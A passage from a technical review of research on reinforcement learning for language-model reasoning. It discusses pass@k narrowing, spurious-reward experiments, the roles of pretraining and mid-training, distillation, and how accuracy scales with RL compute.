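| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

So the trained model gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some of this turnover is due to chance. A model with a success rate of one in n has a 37% chance of failing n times in a row, so two equally good models would each appear to solve some questions that the other can't. But chance alone wouldn't make losses more than three times as common as gains.

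Results varied by task. On one difficult graph-colouring task, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to its 40% with 1,024. Wu and colleagues also found three tasks, including a larger graph-colouring problem, on which the first version of the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. These three results support ProRL's claim, but such tasks were exceptions.

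RL seems to cause at least some of the losses. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same mathematics dataset in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by RL. On Minerva, the RL-trained model scored 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored higher, at 67% compared with 55%. Fine-tuning preserved or increased the number of problems solved on all six tests, while RL reduced it on four.

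More exploration during training may help. *ProRL*'s mathematics scores stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts at each problem, and *BroRL* (2025) reports that raising the number to 512 got past this plateau. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, a group of 16 attempts will contain no correct solution 92% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of 512. Larger groups therefore give RL far more chances to reinforce rare solutions, but they require generating many more answers.

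### Are the base model's successes lucky guesses?

Pass@k gives credit for any correct answer, however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time, so some of the base models' catching up could be due to lucky guesses.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used up to 1,024 attempts to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 checked each chain of thought several times for soundness.

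The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorised the solutions. The RL-trained model had no such clear advantage on two easier tests, where the base model soon found sound solutions, or on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike those in the RL training.

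Wen and colleagues also explain how RL can improve reasoning when it rewards only the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed attempts reach it 10% of the time. Overall, 26% of the answers are right, and the standard deviation of the reward is 0.44. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.5, and flawed ones about −0.4, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more probable. This works only if sound reasoning produces right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, and flawed attempts that happen to reach the right answer are still rewarded. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, the model soon answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its reasoning was still faulty.

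How much luck explains is uncertain. The judge is a small reasoning model and might be too harsh on a base model's less orderly answers, although the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models also catch up on programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores on tests with short numerical answers, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

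*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure called Cover@τ to avoid relying on a single rare success. It is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. In the two-problem example above, the base model covers both problems when τ is 1% and neither when τ is 50%. The RL-trained model covers one problem at either level. The required success rate therefore determines which model has the wider range.

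### Building harder skills from simple ones

A model may be able to do every step of a problem and still almost never get through all of them. If it gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

or about one in 400. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%. The steps have become a little more than twice as reliable, and the full problem about 70 times as likely to succeed.

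Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, tested this idea on four rule systems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. In one of them, a model adds triples of letters position by position, with A as 0 and Z as 25, wrapping from Z back to A. Adding B, B, C to A, C, Z gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

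Before RL, the models failed some chains on all 128 attempts. After RL, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that training on easy tasks can teach models to solve harder ones, even ones that would have given GRPO no signal.

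Failing 128 times in a row doesn't show that a base model had no chance of solving a question. A model that succeeds with probability 0.0024 on each attempt fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but with 2,048 attempts it would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues made at least eight times as many attempts as Wang and colleagues before concluding that a model couldn't solve a question, which helps explain why they found very few new abilities and Wang and colleagues found many.

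RL also made some skills worse. The Llama and Gemma models improved most on the single operations they had done badly, but declined on some they had mastered. Qwen had few such losses. RL maximises the average reward over all the training tasks, so a model can get worse at one task if it gains more on others, as with problem B in the invented example.

### Adding a few worked solutions

Another way to train a model on problems it never solves is to show it a few solutions first. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted every training problem 256 times, and the researchers picked out those it solved very rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on those solutions,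 then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times.

On two years of the AIME and a test of 500 other math problems, the new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed a problem on all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these. Since 350 unsolved cases remained, the models must also have failed in 38 cases where they had succeeded before.

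The result doesn't show that RL alone expanded what the models could do, because they also received solutions from a teacher. No model in the comparison received the teacher's solutions without the RL, so the two contributions can't be separated. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models was a reasoning model distilled from an updated R1, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 17% with 256 attempts. A strict length limit or a formatting problem may have caused many of its failures, so part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit or format answers correctly.

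Still, a few dozen solutions is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in a typical distillation set. Companies also mix imitation and RL in this way, so a limit on RL alone doesn't necessarily limit their models.

### Which decisions carry the gain?

The studies so far compare how often models succeed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead changed a base model's answers as it wrote them, to find out which of RL's effects mattered. They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to test Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO.

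Their main method runs the two models side by side. At each token, it compares the one that the base considers most likely with the one that the RL-trained model considers most likely. If the two agree, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the RL-trained model's choice goes into the answer and the base continues from there. The researchers compared this with simpler changes:

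| Method | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base's own top choice where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL-trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

Using the RL-trained model's choices for only about 4% of the tokens let the base model recover about 90% of the gain from RL. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone recovered about a third of the gain. Since the base model can write the other 96% of a successful solution, it must already have much of the ability to carry out the steps.

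But even 4% meant that the RL-trained model made roughly 250 choices in each combined answer, since those answers averaged about 6,200 tokens. These answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, because every borrowed token affects what the base model writes next. The useful choices were also hard to imitate. In the successful answers that the researchers examined, most of the changes were to ordinary words, and inserting "Wait" by rule made the results much worse. RL seems to have improved the model's judgment about what to do at particular points in a solution.

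The experiment also tested whether RL only makes a model stick to its most probable answers. A sampling method that favours whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability gave no consistent gain on the AIME, and recovered 18% of the gain from RL on an easier math test. So RL does more than reduce randomness, at least on hard problems and with the 8,192-token limit used here.

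The method lost less variety than RL did. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Their lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but their lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter pair. If the pattern holds more widely, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is a side effect that better methods could reduce, not a necessary result of higher accuracy. For now the method is only a research tool because it has to run two models for every token.

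### A rare ability and a useful one

RL can cause most of a model's success at a task even if the base model already had some ability to do it. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and RL raises its success rate to 90%. The base model could already produce correct solutions, but RL caused almost all of the success that a user would see. To get a correct solution from the base model, the user would need about 1,000 attempts on average and a way to check them.

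No number of failed attempts can prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem, either. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle produce a correct solution. If it fails all n attempts, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below roughly 3/n. After 128 failures, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and after 16,384, about 0.02%. Whether RL created an ability therefore depends partly on how low the base model's success rate must be before a researcher says it lacks that ability.

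The dispute matters less than it might seem for dividing the credit for past progress. The benchmarks people cite mostly score one attempt or a few, so a large rise in reliability counts as progress whether or not the ability is new. The studies do support giving pretraining some of the credit, because base models could already find most of the solutions that RL made reliable.

The dispute matters more for forecasts. If RL can only make rare successes common, then the base model's score with many attempts limits how far RL can take it. Even then, RL may have a lot of room to improve the model. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, the trained model solved 28% of the problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69% with 256 attempts. The limit can also rise, because more reliable steps make longer solutions possible, which the next round of RL can reinforce.

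None of these experiments reaches the scale of the leading companies. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on GPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models. The narrowing may be milder in larger models. Wu and colleagues found that one RL-trained model with 14 billion parameters failed only 23 of the 2,441 questions its starting model could solve, and solved 8 that the starting model couldn't.

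## How much depends on what the model learned before RL?

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a language model by RL with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its math scores rose almost as much as they did with rewards for correct answers, but the same training did little or nothing for models from other developers. They concluded that RL can bring out abilities a model already has from pretraining, and that these abilities differ greatly between models.

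### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with extra pretraining on mathematics. They trained copies of it with GRPO for 300 steps on the same questions, changing only the reward rule. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
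|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts by the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Correct rewards raised the score by 29 points. Random rewards, which contain no information about the answers, produced about three quarters of that gain, so only about 8 points depended on knowing the right answers. Correct rewards mattered more on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. They had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

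The researchers repeated the training on models from other families. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Meta's Llama models mostly gained nothing from the meaningless rewards, and some got worse. General-purpose Qwen models improved with every reward except the random one. Models from the same family behaved alike, so the differences between families probably come from their pretraining data.

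Many papers on RL tested their methods only on Qwen, so their results may not hold for other models. Shao and colleagues retested two of those methods, one that trains on a single question and one that rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Both worked well on Qwen but, with a few exceptions, failed on other models.

### What the random rewards changed

Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers on MATH-500. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote a predicted output as well. Its answers were correct 61% of the time when it used code and 28% when it didn't. After RL with any of the meaningless rewards, it used code in about 90% of its answers or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

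That could be a coincidence, so the researchers also made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening cut a small Llama model's accuracy from 37% to 8%. It also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which used code often but badly. RL improved that model mostly by making it use code less.

Correct rewards also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use more code at first, but its use of code later fell as its reasoning in plain language improved. When the researchers stopped rewarding answers that contained Python, the reward for boxed answers no longer helped, while correct rewards still did.

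Shao and colleagues trace the way random rewards favour some habits over others to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the random pushes up and down should cancel on average. If the limit is 20% in either direction, GRPO ignores further rewards for a token whose probability has risen by more than that, but still acts on penalties, which push it back down. Likewise, it ignores penalties once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, but still acts on rewards, which push it back up. A token that starts at 90% can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 108%, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 1% can pass either limit. Over many updates, choices that were already likely tend to become likelier.

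When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and whether a run improved or got worse depended on chance. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* makes the bias from clipping its main explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mostly change how varied a model's choices are, and warns that those choices can become less varied while the model settles on poor solutions. So strengthening a model's existing habits can help if those habits are good, but not if they are bad.

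Rewards for wrong answers need a different explanation, because they do contain information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced largely sound reasoning. An attempt also had to reach a definite answer to earn a reward.

### Memorised questions and weak baselines

Qwen's pretraining text may also have included some of the test questions. It came from across the web, including GitHub, where people store benchmark problems with their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in RL research to this kind of contamination. If a model has memorised a solution but rarely writes it out, almost any training that favours likely text could make the model produce it more often.

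*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this process inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. But the paper counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. A model that simply used Python more often after RL would also start to answer some questions correctly, so this rule partly assumes the paper's conclusion.

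The small gains on the 2025 AIME are what we would expect from contamination, since the model can't have memorised those questions. However, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on familiar benchmark questions when they changed the numbers, which it couldn't have done by reciting memorised answers. When they retold the questions with a different story, it stopped using code. Perhaps the model had learned from many worked examples of the same types of problem, which is somewhere between memorising the test and learning mathematics in general.

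A simpler problem is that the starting scores may be too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did, without any training. Meaningless placeholder text also produced gains. If one prompt can make that much difference, a large gain "from RL" may come mainly from testing the untrained model badly.

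Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism of several RL papers in 2025, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores reported after RL with the scores other people had measured for the same models without it, using ordinary prompts. Some of those prompts included a few solved examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But they argue that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat a method that needs no extra training.

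Both problems are worst for small open models on well-known math tests, the setting of most published RL experiments. They matter less for the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because that gap shows up across many benchmarks and GPT-4o could already follow instructions and give answers in the expected form.

### Making Llama respond to RL

If pretraining explains why Qwen and Llama respond differently, changing what Llama learns before RL should change how it responds. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of poor training signal. In one setting, the model had only eight training problems. In another, 70% of the answers used for grading were wrong. In the third, the researchers had no correct answers and rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

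The first comparison used the model families as they were. Trained on eight math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving on them for about 300 steps and gained 30 points on MATH-500. A Llama model with twice as many parameters nearly reached its best performance on its eight problems within 55 steps, and gained only 11 points on MATH-500. It had largely memorised the answers. Llama's correct answers often came with reasoning that didn't support them, as judged by another language model. Llama also learned wrong answers almost as easily as right ones.

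The researchers then prepared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B in different ways. Some copies had further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, which is only about 0.6% of the 9 trillion tokens in Llama's original pretraining. They also fine-tuned every copy on 43,500 math problems. Half of the copies saw long worked reasoning for each problem, and the other half saw only the finished solution. After RL, the gains on test problems were:

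| Preparation before RL | Eight problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished solutions only | none | none | none |
| Worked reasoning | modest | modest | none |
| Math pretraining, then finished solutions | none | none | modest |
| Math pretraining, then worked reasoning | largest | largest | largest |

After both extra pretraining on mathematics and training on worked reasoning, Llama improved in all three settings, much as Qwen does. Without the worked reasoning, the extra pretraining helped in only one of the three, so it mainly strengthened the effect of the worked reasoning. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama, which had been through far more general post-training, didn't improve in any of them.

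These experiments used deliberately bad training signals, and companies with good signals need less from the starting model. Even the unprepared Llama models made meaningful progress when they had at least 512 problems with correct answers. In the experiment, a fairly easy change in data removed most of Llama's poor response, so that response isn't a fixed property of the model's design.

The *OctoThinker* experiments of 2025 also suggested that the results of RL depend on earlier training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the same GRPO recipe greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed entirely on Llama, whose earlier training included much less reasoning. After mid-training on structured reasoning, Llama models reached results comparable to Qwen's.

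### Varying one stage at a time

Outsiders rarely know what was in a real model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on artificial problems. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic operations inside a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers could set the number of operations and the kind of story separately at every stage of training, and they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

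In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations set in one kind of story. They added few or no problems set in a second kind, all with just two operations. RL then used both kinds of story at every level of difficulty. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting. So RL could build long solutions in a setting where pretraining had covered only the simplest problems, as long as pretraining included enough of them.

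Another experiment measured what mid-training adds. The base models had seen problems of 2 to 10 operations, and the researchers divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL on problems of 11 to 14. To compare the two, they converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each, and L the length of an attempt in tokens. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, one RL problem takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

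The best way to divide compute between mid-training and RL depended on how hard the test problems were. On problems as hard as the training ones, the models got the highest single-attempt accuracy when about 20% of the compute went to RL. On harder problems, which took 15 to 20 operations, they did better when RL got 80%. But RL with no mid-training did worse on these harder problems than both together, by 10.8% in the main comparison. Mid-training seems to establish a skill efficiently, and RL is better at extending it beyond the training examples.

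These models had only 100 million parameters, and their mid-training data closely matched the RL tasks, which isn't always possible in practice. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares a larger model with and without mid-training. After the same fine-tuning, the mid-trained version scored 2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, and it kept about the same lead through 20 steps of RL. Neither version improved during RL, so the run was too short to show whether mid-training makes RL itself more effective.

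### RL before pretraining is finished

Researchers can also vary what a model learns before RL by starting RL partway through pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied RL directly to each one.

RL worked surprisingly early, raising accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. But for the copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, some RL runs failed to improve depending on the random seed, and the reported figures leave those runs out. The pretraining text also contained an unusually large share of mathematics, about 20%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did as well as the usual method of fine-tuning on one solution per problem and then applying RL.

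On harder competition problems, RL from these copies was much less effective. A model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from RL. But pretraining the small model on 10 billion extra tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning substantially increased its gain from RL. Letting the model make more attempts per problem during RL didn't change the final result. On this evidence, the content of pretraining matters more than the size of the model for how much RL can add. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found that chess-playing models gained little from RL when it started from weakly pretrained copies.

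### How far does mid-training get a model?

According to 张's Chinese report *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge said in the September 2026 discussion hosted by Patel that mid-training is badly underrated. He thinks that large amounts of synthetic reasoning data at this stage bring a model 80% of the way to the final RL checkpoint. RL then adjusts how the model uses what it has learned. If that is right, many gains that people credit to RL come from mid-training.

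The estimate is an expert's impression, and its meaning isn't entirely clear. Suppose a base model scores 30 on some test and the finished model scores 80. If mid-training provides 80% of the 50-point gain, the model reaches 70 and RL adds the last 10 points. If mid-training instead brings the model to 80% of its final score, the model reaches 64 and RL adds 16. Either way, the points RL adds may be the hardest to get by imitation.

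Millidge also explained why RL can still add so much. In fine-tuning, a model has to match every token of someone else's reasoning, and most of those tokens don't matter, so the important ones are easily lost in the noise. RL provides far less information, but Ord also acknowledged that this information may be much more useful.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, added in the same discussion that RL changes a model's parameters very little, so it damages other abilities less than fine-tuning does but also adds little new knowledge. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues support the claim about damage. Fine-tuning on math solutions lowered their model's scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged.

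### Better sampling without training

If RL mostly makes a base model's good answers more frequent, a better way of choosing among its answers might do the same job without any training. Karan and Du made this argument in *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think* (2025). One way to favour likely answers is to raise the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

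$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y} p(y)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Raising each to the power α = 4 and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 87%, 11% and 2%, without changing any of the model's parameters. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if the most likely answer is right, but falls from 20% to 2% if the least likely one is.

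A method like this can therefore replace RL only where the model already assigns higher probability to good answers than to bad ones. That fits the test in the previous section, where such sampling helped a little on easier problems but not reliably on the AIME. RL with correct rewards doesn't have this limit, because it can make a rare answer more likely than a common one if a program confirms that the rare one is right. Sampling also has to find likely answers again for every question, which takes extra inference compute, while RL changes the model once.

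### Distillation and where the solutions come from

Distillation is a stronger competitor. DeepSeek showed this with a small model trained on R1's answers, and even the few dozen solutions that Cai and colleagues used seemed to help. How well imitation works depends heavily on the solutions. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their model on one solution to each school math problem, RL gave better single-attempt accuracy. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning alone beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on all of them and then applying RL still gave the best single-attempt accuracy.

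On-policy distillation, a newer method, combines the two approaches. The smaller model writes its own attempts, as in RL, and the teacher scores each token instead of just marking the final answer right or wrong. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) argues that this denser feedback makes training much more efficient.

Results like these show that a model can get most of the benefits of RL without going through much of it, but not that the field could have done without RL, because the best teachers, like R1, were usually trained with RL themselves. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes the 2026 recipes in which a company distills its own specialist models into one. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used RL to train three specialist models from a mid-trained base, then fine-tuned one model on the specialists' solutions and finished with another round of RL. Nvidia distilled more than ten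 teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra in two rounds.

The same question applies to Millidge's 80% figure. If the synthetic reasoning data used in mid-training comes from a previous generation of models trained with RL, part of mid-training's contribution comes from that earlier RL. The size of that part depends on where each company gets its data, which companies rarely disclose.

A developer could avoid an RL-trained teacher by running an ordinary model many times, keeping the attempts that a program marks as correct, and fine-tuning on those. But RL on verifiable tasks also makes successful attempts more probable, so this method is closer to a simple form of RL than to an alternative. Fine-tuning on solutions written by people is a real alternative, but those solutions are expensive and rarely include the false starts and checks that fill a long chain of thought.

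## What does more RL compute buy?

In the two charts that OpenAI published with o1, accuracy on the AIME rises steadily with both RL compute and inference compute, but only about half as steeply with RL compute. Because the compute axes are logarithmic, a gain that takes 10 times as much inference compute would take about 100 times as much RL compute.

### How half the slope becomes 10,000 times the compute

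Each chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute, or two tenfold steps. By Ord's reading, a hundred times more inference compute takes accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute takes it from about 33% to 66%. The gains per tenfold step are

$$\text{inference: }\frac{80-20}{2}=30 \qquad\qquad \text{RL: }\frac{66-33}{2}=16.5$$

Ord rounds the RL slope to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, half the slope for thinking. Going from 20% to 80% then takes four tenfold increases in RL, or 10,000 times more compute. Without the rounding, it takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more, so the 10,000 figure is only a rough order of magnitude. With the rounded slope, matching the gain from n times more thinking takes n² times more RL, so ten times more RL is worth about √10, or 3.2, times more thinking.

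OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed how accuracy on another version of the AIME changed with RL compute. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a thousandfold increase in compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which matches the first chart well.

The rule also predicts how many fewer tokens o3 needs than o1. o3 had about ten times as much RL compute and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. But OpenAI also made other changes between the two models, which may account for some of the saving. Ord observes that GPT-5's similar saving over o3 would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but he doesn't know how much GPT-5 had, so that comparison can't test the rule.

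*How Well Does RL Scale?* extends the estimate to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes a thousandfold increase in inference compute. With an RL slope half the inference slope, a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take the square of that increase, or a million times more RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is very sensitive to small errors in the slopes. If the RL slope were two thirds of the inference slope, the gain would take about 32,000 times more RL compute.

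### Can the slope change?

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the charts have few points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. Ord's revised paper of November 2025 partly addresses the first objection by reproducing a later version of the charts with relative compute marked, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100. The lack of data is a bigger problem, because all the training curves come from one company and one exam, and Ord knows of none from OpenAI for other benchmarks.

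Epoch AI's main objection is that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. In experiments it cites, one training recipe improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope doubled from 15 points to 30, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and that better and more varied tasks have probably helped since. That is plausible, but Epoch AI has no later training curve from OpenAI to confirm it.

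A slope measured on the AIME also doesn't capture improvement in other subjects. According to Epoch AI, much of the work since o1 and o3 went into applying RL to new subjects instead of pushing mathematics and code as far as possible. A company that spreads ten times more RL compute over many subjects may improve its models a lot in those subjects without raising their AIME scores much.

Cursor's Composer 1.5 is one of the few later models with a known increase in RL. With 20 times more RL, it gained about 8 and 6 points on two coding benchmarks, or roughly 6 and 5 points per tenfold increase. These gains aren't directly comparable with the 15 points on the AIME, because some benchmarks are harder to improve on, but they don't suggest that returns had become much better by early 2026.

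### The ceiling and the speed of approach

A straight line can't describe accuracy forever, because it would eventually pass 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the model's accuracy after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is its accuracy before. A is the ceiling, the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited RL on the same data. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. Khatri and colleagues treat B as the main measure of efficiency, and a smaller C_mid also means the model approaches its ceiling sooner.

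Take an invented model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%:

| RL compute | Accuracy if B = 1 | Accuracy if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of C_mid | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| C_mid | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 times C_mid | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 100 times C_mid | 59.6% | 60.0% |

With B = 1, the first two tenfold steps add 16 points each and the third adds 3. A straight line through the first three rows would predict 73% for the last. Ord presumes that OpenAI's points also lie on the middle part of an S-curve, so their slope of 15 points wouldn't continue indefinitely either.

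At its midpoint, the S-curve rises by about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) points for each tenfold increase in compute. A steeper slope on a chart like OpenAI's could therefore come from a higher ceiling (A), greater efficiency (B) or both. The difference matters because greater efficiency only saves compute, while a higher ceiling lets the model reach scores that no amount of extra training could have reached under the lower one.

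Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which choices affect which. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each.

| Change to the training | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
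| Newer update formulas (CISPO or GSPO) in place of DAPO's | Higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Chips that generate answers continuously during training | Same ceiling, reached sooner |
| More attempts per problem, but fewer problems | Almost none |

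Arithmetic precision can affect how much a model gains from RL. RL systems usually generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO-style formulas depend on the ratio of those probabilities, so tiny errors can distort the updates. Fixing this produced a gain of 9 points, which shows that a low ceiling may come from a technical fault rather than a limit on what RL can teach the model.

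The ceiling also depends on how the choices are combined. Khatri and colleagues combined the best ones in a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals hardly affected the ceiling and mainly made training less efficient. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when the other choices were in place, although it still helped a larger one.

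Two of the changes in the table, longer attempts and larger batches, look worse at first and do better only with more compute, so a researcher who ran only small experiments would reject them. Model size mattered more than any change to the recipe. A larger model beat the small model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute the small model used.

### How far ahead can researchers predict?

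For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict performance over the next 50,000. The model's performance closely matched the prediction. This is a good result, but it covers only a doubling of compute, while Ord's argument concerns factors of thousands. The run was also small by commercial standards. Ord notes that xAI, the company behind the Grok models, trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ignoring differences between chips, that cluster would use 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

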